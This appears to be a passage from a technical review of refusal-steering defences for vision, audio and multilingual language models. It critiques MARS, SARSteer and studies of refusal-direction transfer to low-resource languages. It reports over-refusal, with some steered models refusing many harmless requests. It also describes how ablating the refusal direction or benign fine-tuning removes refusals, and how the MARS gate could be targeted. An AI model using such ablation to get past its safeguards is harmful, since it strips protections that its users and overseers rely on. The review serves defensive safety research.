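The versions of CMRM and ShiftDC that correct each request separately need a text version of the request to compare it with. Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering (MARS), by D'Incà and colleagues, needs neither this text version nor unsafe images, because it takes its refusal direction from text and its neutral reference point from randomly coloured pictures. D'Incà and colleagues tested it mostly on recent open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters.

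### Why the text direction fails when used directly

D'Incà and colleagues start with 100 harmful and 100 harmless text prompts. They keep the harmful ones that the model refuses and the harmless ones that it answers, and compute the difference-in-means direction at the last input token of every layer. Their first attempt at steering used this direction, scaled to length 1, without any correction for images:

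h′ = h + α(h · r̂) r̂

The push is larger the further the state lies along r̂, so it should be larger for harmful inputs. To test this, three models were asked to caption images from ViSU, a collection of about 5,000 pairs of safe and unsafe pictures. At most layers, the steered models refused more of the unsafe images, which suggests that the text direction carries over to images to some extent. But they also refused many safe images. Gemma 3 refused 96.4% of the safe images at layer 10. Raising α generally increased refusals of both safe and unsafe images and lowered scores on exam questions.

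This happened because both safe and unsafe images had a large positive component along the refusal direction. Suppose unsafe images score 9 along r̂ and safe ones score 5. The difference is useful for telling them apart, but both scores are positive, so the formula pushes both towards refusal.

### The method in order

MARS computes the average m from 128 coloured images and re-centres h as h_c = h − m. If the coloured images score 7 in the example, unsafe images now score 2 and safe ones −2. Like any constant offset, re-centring moves the zero point, here to between the two groups, but leaves the gap at 4. D'Incà and colleagues report that a separation score based on cosine similarity rises after re-centring, but this is at least partly because removing a large shared component shortens the vectors. The coloured images also may not fall between the two groups. If they scored 4, safe and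 unsafe images would both stay positive.

**The one-sided gate.** The steering vector s, given in the background section, is zero unless the re-centred score h_c · r̂ is positive.

**Strength.** MARS measures the distance R from h_c to the nearer of two averages, one for the text prompts that the model answered and one for those it refused. It then rescales s to length R. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the whole edit reduces to

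h′ = h + R r̂ if h_c · r̂ > 0, and h′ = h otherwise

The size of the score cancels out, so an image that barely passes the gate gets about as strong a push as one far beyond it. D'Incà and colleagues call the sphere of radius R a "trust region" and argue that steps inside it keep the state in a familiar region. The limit prevents arbitrarily long steps, but the step is along r̂, not toward either average. For example, with text averages at (−2, 0) and (2, 0), an image state at (1, 6) has R ≈ 6.1 and moves to (7.1, 6), which increases its distance from the nearest average to about 7.9.

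The formula also adds the step to h rather than h_c. MARS therefore leaves the shift caused by the picture in place, whereas CMRM removes it. MARS uses re-centring to set whether and how strongly to steer.

**Layer and position.** MARS steers at one layer, which it chooses by adding three scores computed mainly from text. The scores measure whether a second set of prompts gives a similar direction, how well the layer separates harmful from harmless prompts, and how clearly harmless prompts fall on the accepting side. The chosen layers ranged from 22 to 26. MARS edits every input position but only the first generated token, because the opening of a response largely determines whether the rest is a refusal.

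### Refusals of images and videos

The table shows the percentage of ViSU images that each model refused to caption. AdaSteer is a steering method developed for text. SASA trains a classifier on hidden states, with unsafe images as part of the training data, and replaces flagged answers with a fixed refusal. Without a defence, the models refused at most 0.5% of safe images.

| Model | Unsafe, no defence | Unsafe, AdaSteer | Unsafe, MARS | Safe, MARS | Unsafe, SASA | Safe, SASA |
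|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 | 18.7 | 43.3 | 1.3 | 90.0 | 71.1 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 68.1 | 7.3 | 64.2 | 15.2 |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 11.2 | 13.6 | 70.4 | 10.3 | 60.2 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2 | 18.6 | 78.5 | 2.2 | 20.1 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9 | 23.9 | 51.1 | 0.6 | 65.1 | 13.7 |

MARS did much better than AdaSteer here, and on Molmo2 and Qwen3-VL it beat the trained classifier on both safe and unsafe images. It is less clear whether a model should refuse these requests. Describing a violent picture differs from helping someone commit violence, so a low refusal rate for captions is weaker evidence of an alignment gap than a harmful answer would be.

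HADES is a more direct test, because its requests ask for harmful help. With the original harmful wording, the five undefended models already refused 76.6% to 96.5% of requests. D'Incà and colleagues therefore replaced the text with a neutral request for detailed instructions on how to perform the activity named in the picture. Refusals fell to between 16.7% and 18% for Gemma 3, Molmo2 and InternVL, and to 62.0% and 65.3% for the two Qwen models. MARS raised the rate to 59.2% for Gemma 3 and to between 88.3% and 99.5% for the others. (For Molmo2, the main results give 95.8% and the appendix 92.0%.) AdaSteer came fairly close on Qwen3.5, with 92.4%, but lowered Gemma 3's rate to 11.4%. SASA, whose training data included jailbreaks, did slightly better than MARS on four models and much better on Gemma 3.

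These rates come from keyword matching, which can count an unsafe response as a refusal. With MARS, 88.3% of InternVL's responses on HADES contained a refusal phrase, but a safety classifier judged only 79.8% of all responses safe. So at least 8.5% of all responses contained a refusal phrase but were judged unsafe.

For video, D'Incà and colleagues used Video-SafetyBench, with 2,264 pairs of an unsafe video and a harmless-sounding request.

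| Refusals, Video-SafetyBench (%) | No defence | AdaSteer | MARS | SASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo2 | 28.8 | 39.6 | 69.2 | 88.1 |
| InternVL 3.5 | 4.7 | 6.6 | 11.9 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3-VL | 28.8 | 49.7 | 88.2 | 40.3 |
| Qwen3.5 | 26.2 | 67.8 | 78.2 | 88.6 |

D'Incà and colleagues describe InternVL's gain as a 2.5-fold increase, in line with the other models, but InternVL still failed to refuse 88% of the requests. SASA's much higher refusal rate suggests that InternVL's hidden states contain usable information about unsafe videos, and that the text direction or the reference point misses it.

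Neither HADES nor the video test included a matching set of harmless requests, so they don't show how often MARS would refuse to explain a picture of the word "knit" or a cooking video. One published example gives some reason for concern. A user asked Qwen3-VL how to organise public opposition to an election candidate, based on a sign in a video. The undefended model gave advice on planning a lawful protest. With MARS, the model gave much the same advice but began with "I can't help with organizing illegal or harmful activities", so the response counts as a successful refusal under the keyword rule.

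MARS relies on the language model already refusing some harmful prompts. LLaVA-1.5-13B refused only 33 of the 100 harmful text prompts, so MARS derived the model's refusal direction from those 33. MARS still raised the model's refusal rate, which was near zero, by 32.1 percentage points on HADES and 28.1 on ViSU. That is a real improvement for such a weakly aligned model, but the model still did not refuse roughly two-thirds of the harmful inputs.

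D'Incà and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows the defence. The gate would be an obvious target, since the defence applies no steering to an image whose re-centred score is below zero.

### What carries the result, and what it costs

Removing re-centring affected the five models very differently. The table gives refusal rates on ViSU in per cent and their difference, selectivity, in percentage points.

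| Model | MARS: safe | MARS: unsafe | Selectivity | No re-centring: safe | No re-centring: unsafe | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1.3 | 43.3 | 42.0 | 4.0 | 26.4 | 22.4 |
| Molmo2 | 7.3 | 68.1 | 60.8 | 99.2 | 97.1 | −2.1 |
| InternVL 3.5 | 10.3 | 70.4 | 60.1 | 63.9 | 72.8 | 8.9 |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.2 | 78.5 | 76.3 | 14.8 | 97.9 | 83.1 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.6 | 51.1 | 50.5 | 5.3 | 66.4 | 61.1 |

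Re-centring makes the defence usable on Molmo2 and InternVL, which otherwise refuse most safe images. The two Qwen models are more selective without it, though a system that refuses 14.8% of harmless images would annoy its users. Estimating m takes very little data. Using 8 coloured images instead of 128 changed refusals of unsafe images by less than 5 percentage points on every model.

Choosing a single layer mattered just as much. When D'Incà and colleagues steered all layers, refusals of unsafe images fell below 1% on Gemma 3 and Molmo2, and InternVL's score on MMMU-Pro, a set of exam questions with pictures, fell from 36.5 to 18.0. The gate, which keeps the method from pushing negative states away from refusal, contributed less. Removing it barely changed refusal rates and lowered MMMU-Pro scores by 0.5 to 2.2 points.

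D'Incà and colleagues' conclusion that MARS preserves utility holds for four of the five models, whose scores on MMMU and MMMU-Pro stayed within 0.1 points of the originals. Qwen3.5 fell from 50.8 to 38.2 on MMMU and from 35.6 to 24.5 on MMMU-Pro, losing about a quarter and a third of its score. D'Incà and colleagues call this "modest over-refusal", which understates it, and they don't report how many of the lost answers were refusals. The problem didn't show up in the caption test, where the same model refused only 0.6% of safe ViSU images. AdaSteer, the text-only method, may be the better choice for Qwen3.5. It raised the model's exam scores to 52.0 and 41.0, and refused slightly more on MM-SafetyBench, 80.0% against 76.9% for MARS.

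### Do pictures push a model towards refusal or away from it?

Zou and colleagues, who developed ShiftDC, found that pictures move hidden states towards "safe", while D'Incà and colleagues found that states with pictures lie towards refusal. Both groups read the last input token, so token position doesn't explain the difference. But they used different reference points, so both findings can be true even of the same model. Zou and colleagues compared each request with its own captioned version, whereas D'Incà and colleagues measured the state's raw component along the refusal direction. In the earlier example, an unsafe image scores 9. If the same request would score 12 as text, the picture has moved it 3 towards the safe side, but its score is still positive.

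The models also differ in how they behave. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, attached a white picture to 1,319 harmless requests that sound risky and 655 harmful ones. They tested 17 open models, some with reasoning both on and off, which made 22 settings. For each setting they computed a threshold

c = −½(z(H) + z(F))

where H and F are the shares of harmful and harmless requests refused, and z converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. A lower c means that the model refuses more of both. The blank picture clearly moved the threshold in 17 settings, making 10 stricter and 7 looser. The table shows refusal rates for six of them.

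| Setting | Harmless: text → blank picture (%) | Harmful: text → blank picture (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.5 → 15.6 | 76.9 → 92.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 50.3 → 77.6 | 96.9 → 98.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 50.8 → 27.8 | 97.5 → 93.4 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, reasoning off | 31.5 → 27.8 | 95.4 → 89.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, "Clean" | 20.9 → 4.8 | 61.8 → 29.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, "Mixed" | 56.8 → 71.9 | 87.2 → 95.4 |

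The results for Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL-Instruct fit the account of D'Incà and colleagues, and those for the "Clean" version of LLaVA-1.5 fit that of Zou and colleagues. But models in the same family can shift in opposite ways. The "Mixed" version of LLaVA-1.5, whose training included VLGuard's safety examples, became stricter, and the reasoning edition of Qwen3-VL-8B became looser. Earlier studies that tested only harmful requests could easily miss the shifts toward strictness, because many models already refuse nearly all such requests in text and have little room to refuse more.

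Everyday photographs had almost the same effect as the blank picture, with a correlation of 0.97 across settings for a single photo. This supports using meaningless images to estimate the shift. But when Wei, Li and colleagues added noise to HADES pictures, they found that clearer harmful content moved LLaVA-1.5-7B's states further towards those of requests it answers harmfully. An average over coloured images cannot capture that part of the shift.

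Subtracting the average shift that a picture causes in the hidden state raised refusals in one experiment and lowered them in another. Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, subtracted the average shift caused by harmless images from requests with jailbreak images. At layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, this raised refusals from 15.9% to 61.9%, while a random vector of the same length changed nothing. Zhang and colleagues subtracted the shift caused by a blank picture at layer 18 of Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, and refusals of 100 harmless requests fell from 81 to 64. Adding the same vector to text-only requests raised refusals from 44 to 65. The tests used different requests, and Yin and colleagues included only harmful requests that the model refused in text, so their sample could not show a picture making the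 model refuse more. Even so, the correction that made LLaVA refuse more could make Qwen3-VL-Instruct refuse less.

A fixed correction therefore needs recalibrating for each model, and probably again after any new safety training or change of reasoning mode. In all five models that Yin and colleagues tested, subtracting the shift restored more refusals at the late layer than at the early one. In some models, the last input token may be the wrong place to measure the state. Zhang and colleagues found that a blank picture changed how often Kimi-VL and the "Mixed" LLaVA refused without moving their states along the refusal direction at that token. MARS needs only a handful of coloured images to recompute its reference point. Checking the result is harder because it requires harmless and harmful requests of the kind the model will actually receive, including the unsafe images that the method was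 meant to do without.

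## Spoken requests: using the text model's refusal signal

Audio language models are built much like vision-language models, with a speech encoder in place of the image encoder. Qwen2-Audio, for example, uses an encoder based on the speech recogniser Whisper, connected to the language model by a small network called the projector. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, argue that such models inherit their refusals of spoken requests from safety training on text, and that no safety training on audio reinforces them. A spoken request, like a picture, may therefore produce hidden states outside the region where the language model learned to refuse.

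The size of the alignment gap varies widely. Roh and colleagues found that three open models gave harmful answers to between 0.19% and 7.69% of requests in spoken versions of AdvBench, a standard set of plainly harmful requests. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) found that leading models refuse harmful requests about as often in speech as in text. The gap is larger on Figstep-audio, a set of 250 spoken harmful questions. According to *SARSteer*, Qwen2-Audio answered 51.6% of them harmfully, while Qwen2, a text model of the same family, gave harmful answers to 10.0% of the typed versions.

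### A steering vector from a typed refusal

SARSteer (Safe-Ablated Refusal Steering) first appeared in October 2025. Its developers began with two steering vectors computed from speech. They paired harmful questions ("How can I make a fake bank statement?") with harmless rewrites ("How can I obtain an official bank statement?") and converted both to speech with a text-to-speech system. One vector ran from the average hidden state of the harmful questions to that of the safe ones. The other ran from harmful questions the model had answered to those it had refused. Both made Qwen2-Audio less safe, raising its attack success rate on Figstep-audio from 51.6% to 84.0% and 90.8%.

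To find out why, *SARSteer* plotted the hidden states in two dimensions. Typed harmful and safe questions overlapped in the early layers and separated in the middle ones, while spoken ones were separate at every layer. The paper concludes that spoken harmful and safe questions share no region that a steering path could pass through, and that the refusal signal should come from text instead.

The method therefore runs each of 100 harmful spoken questions twice, once unchanged and once with the typed sentence "I cannot assist with that." added to the instruction. The steering vector at each layer is the average difference:

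v = mean h(speech, instruction + refusal sentence) − mean h(speech, instruction)

Because both runs use the same recording, much of its contribution cancels. The borrowing is mixed, since the refusal sentence is text but every hidden state comes from a run that also contains speech.

A second step aims to protect safe questions. Principal component analysis finds the ten directions along which the states of 100 safe spoken questions vary most. With these directions as the columns of a matrix U, the method removes the vector's components along them and adds the rest to the hidden state:

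v⊥ = v − UUᵀv

h′ = h + 0.1 v⊥

Harmful and safe questions receive the same push because there is no gate. *SARSteer* argues that the push hardly affects refusal of safe questions, because their states lie mostly within the span of U. But the position of a state doesn't determine how strongly refusal responds to a push from there. If a single linear score w · h governed refusal, the push would raise that score by 0.1 (w · v⊥) for every question. Safe questions could still be answered if their scores started further below the refusal threshold. The published measurements fit this explanation, since harmful questions averaged −552 along v⊥ and safe ones −651. Whatever the reason, the second step seems to help. Without it, the attack success rate was similar but the balance between justified and needless refusals was worse.

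The table gives results on Figstep-audio. A language model judged attack success, and keyword matching counted refusals. Selectivity is calculated from the paper's "balanced refusal rate", which equals (1 + selectivity)/2.

| Model | Attack success (%): no defence → SARSteer | Selectivity (points): no defence → SARSteer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 51.6 → 10.8 | 40.4 → 59.9 |
| Kimi-Audio | 15.6 → 10.0 | 22.8 → 77.6 |
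| MiDashengLM | 12.8 → 0.0 | 14.4 → 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 42.0 → 31.2 | 43.6 → 60.4 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 7.2 → 5.2 | 90.6 → 88.0 |
| Voxtral-Mini-3B | 34.0 → 30.0 | 42.8 → 38.4 |

The attack success rate fell on all six models, but selectivity fell on three of them. Only Qwen2-Audio showed a very large drop in harmful answers. Without a defence, 51.6% of Qwen2-Audio's responses counted as harmful and 62.0% as refusals, so at least 13.6% counted as both.

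Over-refusal was at most 1.6% of safe questions on the last three models in the table. AdaShield, a typed safety instruction, lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's attack success rate to 25.2%, further than SARSteer did, but made the model refuse 54.4% of safe questions. On AirBench, a test of general audio understanding scored out of 10, SARSteer raised Qwen2-Audio's average by 0.1 and lowered Kimi-Audio's by 0.1.

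An outside test found far more over-refusal. In *AEGIS*, which proposes a rival defence, Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026) fitted SARSteer to their own data and applied it to Qwen2-Audio. Unsafe answers fell on three sets of audio jailbreaks, for example from 42.5% to 26.9% on dialogues with several speakers. But refusals of harmless spoken requests from XSTest rose by 41.6 points from an already high 36.8%. The different fitting data may partly explain the higher over-refusal.

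### Why clear separation doesn't rule out steering

The argument against speech-derived vectors is weak. A difference-in-means direction is informative because harmful and harmless states differ along it, and steering doesn't require the two groups to overlap. In the shifted-target example from the background section, they don't overlap, yet adding a vector restores the right refusals.

The first speech vector also has the opposite sign from the usual refusal direction, which is the harmful average minus the harmless one. Adding the speech vector moves a harmful question towards questions that the model answers, so if the direction works, it should raise the attack success rate. The rate rose on all five chat models tested this way, and on Qwen3-Omni it went from 7.2% to 62.8%. *SARSteer* describes these vectors as noise, which is hard to reconcile with those increases. Reversing the sign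 would be an easy way to test whether the direction works.

The sign doesn't explain why the second vector failed, since that vector pointed towards refusal and still raised the rate on four of the five models. Perhaps the questions a model refuses differ in subject from those it answers, and the vector partly encodes the subject. Steering many layers at once may also have made the results worse, as D'Incà and colleagues found when they applied MARS to every layer.

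It is also unclear whether the early separation reflects harm. The same questions overlapped in the early layers when given as text, so wording alone probably isn't the cause. *SARSteer* points to the encoder, which processes the speech through 32 layers before the language model receives it. Differences between the recordings, such as length or intonation, could also cause the separation. Comparing two groups of harmless recordings would be a useful control.

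The numerical evidence is also inconclusive. Centred kernel alignment, a similarity measure, was 0.06 between harmful and safe speech, compared with 0.67 between harmful and safe text. But this measure subtracts each group's average before comparing the groups, so it can't detect how far apart the averages are.

Speech-derived vectors do work for another purpose, improving reasoning. In *Nudging Hidden States*, Ieong, Chen and colleagues (2026) computed vectors from the difference between runs with and without a cue to reason step by step. Across four audio models, vectors from spoken maths problems improved accuracy on spoken questions by an average of 1.4 percentage points, and vectors from typed problems improved it by 2.5. The text vectors also needed fewer examples, so text may be the better source.

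### Removing the direction at different points

In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) tested where refusal of spoken requests depends on such a direction. They recorded 588 harmful requests in a synthetic voice, each paired with a benign request on a related subject. They computed a difference-in-means direction at the projector and at several layers of the language model, then ablated it at one place at a time. In the main test, they used requests from categories of harm they had not used to compute the direction.

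Their main measure is a *refusal margin*, taken at the first token of the response:

G = log Σ_R exp(z) − log Σ_C exp(z)

Here z is the score the model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities. R contains tokens that typically open refusals, such as "I'm" and "Sorry", and C contains tokens that open compliant answers, such as "Sure" and "Here". A higher G means the model leans more towards refusal. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Omni, whose language model has 28 layers.

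| Place of ablation | Change in refusal margin |
|---|---|
| Projector, one direction | −0.013 |
| Projector, 16 directions together | −0.14 |
| Layer 8 | −0.10 |
| Layer 14 | −2.51 |
| Layer 16 | −7.10 |
| Layer 17 | −9.19 |
| Layer 20 | −5.43 |

The average margin started at 6.85, so ablation at layer 16 reduced it to about zero. In the four other models, ablation also had much larger effects in the language model than at the audio interface. The encoder still matters, because replacing its whole output with zeros lowered the margin by 4.7. At the projector, the information may be spread over more directions than Foo and Lee removed, or over particular moments in the recording.

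They also added the speech-derived direction at layer 16 to the states of benign spoken requests. This raised the margin by 7.24, whereas random directions lowered it by 0.24. So, at least for this model and measure, a direction derived from speech can push the model towards refusal.

To test transfer from text, Foo and Lee typed the same prompts into Qwen2.5-Omni's language model, bypassing the speech components, and computed a text direction there. Removing it while the model processed speech had 99% of the effect of removing the speech direction. Transfer from speech to text was weaker, at 73%, and the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.76. The speech direction kept 75% of its effect on paraphrased recordings, so shared wording can't fully explain the result. The model could still be forming something like an internal transcript and then processing it as text.

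A difference in form between the harmful and benign prompts inflates some of these numbers. The harmful prompts were natural commands, but the benign ones came from templates. When Foo and Lee recomputed the direction with natural benign prompts from XSTest, the effect at layer 16 shrank from −7.10 to −1.79, which was still far larger than the −0.03 at layer 8.

### Signals that don't control the response

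At layer 8, the direction separated harmful from benign requests almost perfectly (AUC of at least 0.997), yet removing it hardly changed the margin. A researcher who chose a steering layer by separation alone could pick this one and get little effect. The early layers may still matter in combination. Removing the directions at layers 8 to 15 together lowered the margin by 6.01, possibly because later layers can compensate for a loss at one layer but not at many. This test can't confirm that explanation, because removing the direction at layer 15 alone has a large effect.

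Changing the margin doesn't always change the answer. In four models, ablation lowered the margin by similar amounts, between 5.6 and 7.7. It turned 75% of refusals into harmful answers on Qwen2.5-Omni and 49% on Voxtral, but only 10% on Ultravox and none on DeSTA2.5. The last two started with higher margins, 13.1 and 8.2, so they may have stayed on the refusing side. A repair could likewise fail if a model starts too far on the complying side. The test that added the direction to benign requests measured only the margin, so it doesn't show that the model would have refused them.

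### Encoder or language model?

The evidence favours repairing the inherited language model, mainly in its middle and late layers. Han, Choi and Takahashi (2026), in *Where Is Rank-1 DiM Refusal Intervenable in Multimodal LM Derivatives?*, reached a similar result for attacks. Removing the text refusal direction in the language model produced more harmful answers, while removing directions fitted in the encoder or projector did not. Roh and colleagues fine-tuned audio models on harmless recordings while keeping the encoder fixed. In the worst case, Kimi-Audio's rate of harmful answers on spoken AdvBench rose from 4.62% to 87.12%. The fixed encoder can't have caused this increase. A typed safety instruction brought the rate back to nearly zero in the fine-tuned models they tested, so it is an important baseline for any steering method.

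A signal that doesn't itself control refusal can still be used to decide when to intervene. Liao and colleagues read a risk score from a middle layer and use it to activate small trained modules in later layers. Across six audio models, this lowered the average unsafe rate from 17.9% to 0.4%, or to 2.6% on jailbreak sets left out of training. The 0.4% result came with a 6.3-point rise in over-refusal. On Qwen2-Audio, over-refusal rose by 5.3 points with this gating and by 21.9 points when the modules were always active. The method requires training on harmful audio, which borrowing a signal from text is supposed to avoid.

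Some failures on spoken requests have little to do with speech. When Liao and colleagues gave Qwen2-Audio Whisper transcripts instead of recordings, its unsafe rate on dialogues with several speakers fell from 42.5% to 3.2%, much lower than with SARSteer. However, transcription raised the rate from 16.7% to 31.1% on a set that includes disguised and multilingual requests, which the text model does not reliably refuse.

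A transcript also misses cues to risk that are audible only in the speaker's voice or the background. *VoxSafeBench* found that leading models usually identify these cues when asked about them and respond appropriately when the text states them, but often fail to act on them when they are present only in the audio. In those cases the encoder has apparently passed on the information, so the repair is needed in the language model.

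## Languages: how far the English refusal direction carries

A refusal direction computed from English might carry over more easily to other languages than to pictures or speech, because requests in other languages reach the model as text, without a separate encoder. It carries over well to languages where the model already refuses most harmful requests. In the least-resourced languages, where repair matters most, it restores only some of the missing refusals, and few tests have checked whether the model still answers harmless requests.

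### A shared direction in 14 languages

Wang and colleagues built PolyRefuse, a set of harmful and harmless prompts in 14 languages, by machine-translating English prompts into the other 13. They gave each model 572 harmful prompts per language, translated the responses back into English and used WildGuard, a safety classifier, to detect refusals. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that each model did not refuse (its compliance rate) in six of the languages.

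| Model | English | German | Arabic | Thai | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.9 | 3.5 | 6.1 | 10.0 | 29.2 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.6 | 13.5 | 16.3 | 21.0 | 23.4 | 74.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.4 | 1.4 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 7.9 | 56.6 |

They then computed a difference-in-means direction in each language, using only harmful prompts that the model leaned towards refusing. The directions were nearly parallel. To test whether refusals in other languages depend on the English direction, they ablated it, and compliance rose in every language. Ablating the German, Chinese or Thai direction worked about as well. In Yoruba, ablating the English direction raised Gemma's compliance from 57% to 87%, so most of Gemma's Yoruba refusals depend on the same direction as its English refusals. Ablation can only remove existing refusals, so this result doesn't show that the direction can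 supply the missing ones.

Adding the English refusal direction is closer to a repair. On Gemma, it reduced compliance with harmful prompts to 0% in most languages and from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. Gemma already refused at least 92% of these prompts in every language except Yoruba, so there was little to repair in the others. The test also used only harmful prompts, so it doesn't show how often adding the direction would make Gemma refuse harmless ones.

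### How a shared direction can coexist with a safety gap

Cosine similarity compares only the directions in which harmful and harmless prompts differ. It doesn't measure how far apart the two groups are or where they lie relative to the refusal threshold.

In the two-coordinate example from the background section, harmful English requests have the state (4, 0), harmless ones have (0, 0), and the model refuses when the first coordinate is above 2. Suppose that in another language harmful requests average (1, 2) and harmless ones average (0, 2). The difference between them, (1, 0), is parallel to the English difference of (4, 0), but both averages are below the threshold, so the model answers everything. Adding 1.5 to the first coordinate raises the averages to 2.5 and 1.5, and the model refuses only the harmful requests. Adding the full English difference raises them to 5 and 4, and the model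 refuses everything. If individual prompts also vary by 1 in either direction on the first coordinate, the two groups overlap and no fixed addition can separate them completely.

Wang and colleagues attribute the safety gap mainly to poor separation of this kind. They measured it with the silhouette score, which compares each state's average distance a to its own group with its average distance b to the other group:

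s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The average over all prompts is near 1 for compact, distant groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. On Llama-3.1-8B it was 0.50 for English, 0.22 for German and 0.32 for Yoruba. English has the best separation, as the explanation predicts. But Yoruba scores higher than German, even though the model complies with 83% of harmful prompts in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmful Yoruba prompts form a compact group that still lies close to the harmless one. Even so, poor separation on this score cannot be the whole explanation, and the groups' position relative to the threshold probably matters too.

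Another of their experiments, in six languages, supports this. They took the model's average internal state on harmful prompts it had answered, subtracted the average for those it had refused, and removed this difference from its states on the answered prompts. The model then complied with between 0% and 25% of them, so a simple shift could correct most of these failures. However, they computed the difference from the same harmful prompts, not from English ones, and Yoruba was not among the six languages.

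### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in PolyRefuse. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added three more: Belarusian; Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken mainly in Russia; and Tajik, which is closely related to Persian. Ivanova used one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, to repeat the experiments of Wang and colleagues. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts the model complied with.

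| Language | No change | English direction added | English direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9 | not reported | 99.8 |
| Belarusian | 24.7 | 1 | 99.8 |
| Bashkir | 87.9 | 41 | 97.7 |
| Tajik | 92.0 | 43 | 99.1 |

Adding the English direction reduced compliance by 49 points in Tajik, the largest drop of the three languages. Ivanova describes the effect as weakest in Tajik because compliance remained highest there, but it also started highest. Relative to the starting rate, compliance fell by 96% in Belarusian and by 53% in both Bashkir and Tajik. Wang and colleagues found a similar drop of 52% in Yoruba on Gemma.

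Ablation has a ceiling problem. Compliance in Tajik can rise by at most 8 points, from 92% to 100%, so even a perfect result looks small next to the 75-point rise in Belarusian. Ivanova therefore divides the change by the room that was left:

Δ = (c_post − c_base) / (1 − c_base)

Here c_base and c_post are the compliance rates before and after ablation. For the English direction in Tajik, Δ = (0.991 − 0.920) / (1 − 0.920) = 0.89, so ablation removed 89% of refusals. The next table gives Δ for every pair, and some values are calculated from Ivanova's compliance rates.

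| Source of the direction | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Belarusian | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Bashkir | 0.01 | 0.25 | −1.30 | −0.91 |
| Tajik | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Ivanova concludes that directions from the strongly misaligned languages, Bashkir and Tajik, do not reliably change refusal in any language. This is fair for Bashkir but too strong for Tajik, whose direction removed 63% of refusals in Belarusian and 30% in English, though none in Tajik itself.

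Large negative values of Δ can also mislead, because when compliance can rise by only 8 or 12 points, a small change in compliance produces a large change in Δ. The −1.30 for Bashkir is a fall in compliance from 88% to 72%. That is too large to be sampling error, but ablating the direction may have disrupted the model's answers in Bashkir, so the fall doesn't show that the direction works strongly in reverse.

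This model's silhouette scores follow the safety gap more closely than those of Wang and colleagues did: 0.356 for English, 0.169 for Belarusian, 0.085 for Yoruba, 0.065 for Tajik and 0.046 for Bashkir. The scores are from layer 30, where the Bashkir direction is almost at a right angle to the English one. The differences between harmful and harmless prompts most resemble the English direction at layers 35 to 40 for Bashkir and at layers 20 to 25 for Tajik. These languages may have a refusal signal at a different depth, and a direction taken from those layers might transfer better.

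In Belarusian, the model complied with about 24% of harmful prompts but gave harmful answers to only 16%, since some of its compliant answers were harmless. This gap could be wider in Bashkir and Tajik if the model understands them poorly or if the translations contain errors. Ivanova, who is not natively proficient in Belarusian, Bashkir or Tajik, checked the machine translations using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian, and had the least confidence in the Bashkir ones.

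### Clamping refusal in Igala, Igbo, Hausa and Yoruba

Faruna (2026), in *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, tried the English direction as a repair in four languages spoken in Nigeria, with Swahili and Arabic for comparison. The direction v̂ comes from 100 harmful and 50 harmless English prompts. Instead of adding a fixed amount, the method sets a minimum score α along v̂:

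h′ = h + max(0, α − h · v̂) v̂

The clamp raises any score below α to α and leaves other states unchanged. Its drawback is that it can erase the difference between harmful and harmless requests along v̂. If harmful requests score 1 and harmless ones −3, setting α to 3 moves both groups to 3, while a fixed addition would keep them 4 apart.

The results varied widely between models. Faruna reports them at the best strength for each language, so choosing the strength required test prompts in that language, although computing the direction did not.

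- **Llama-3.1-70B:** refusals of harmful prompts rose by 96 to 100 percentage points in the four Nigerian languages. Faruna did not measure refusals of harmless ones.
- **Llama-3-8B:** refusals of harmful prompts rose by about 80 points in the same languages, but the model also refused 98% to 100% of harmless prompts.
- **Mistral-7B:** the gain was 75 points in Igala and 25 in Yoruba, with 6% and 8% of harmless prompts refused.

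Qwen2.5-7B has the most complete results. The table shows refusal rates in per cent at the highest strength, and the resulting selectivity in points.

| Language | Harmful: before → after | Harmless: after | Selectivity: after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Igbo | 22 → 60 | 10 | 50 |
| Igala | 2 → 51 | 6 | 45 |
| Yoruba | 1 → 36 | 24 | 12 |
| Hausa | 4 → 55 | 50 | 5 |
| Swahili | 2 → 13 | 12 | 1 |
| Arabic | 11 → 1 | 0 | 1 |

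In Hausa, the model became almost as likely to refuse harmless requests as harmful ones. Faruna's abstract reports over-refusal below 8% on Mistral and Qwen, but on Qwen this is true of only one of the four Nigerian languages, Igala.

Some of the outputs flagged as refusals were not genuine refusals. Faruna read 128 outputs by hand and found that on the 70B model, 92% of the flagged refusals in Yoruba and 84% in Igala were genuine. On the smaller models, most were replies expressing uncertainty about the language. The measured gains on Mistral and Qwen are therefore upper limits, and the true gains may be well below them.

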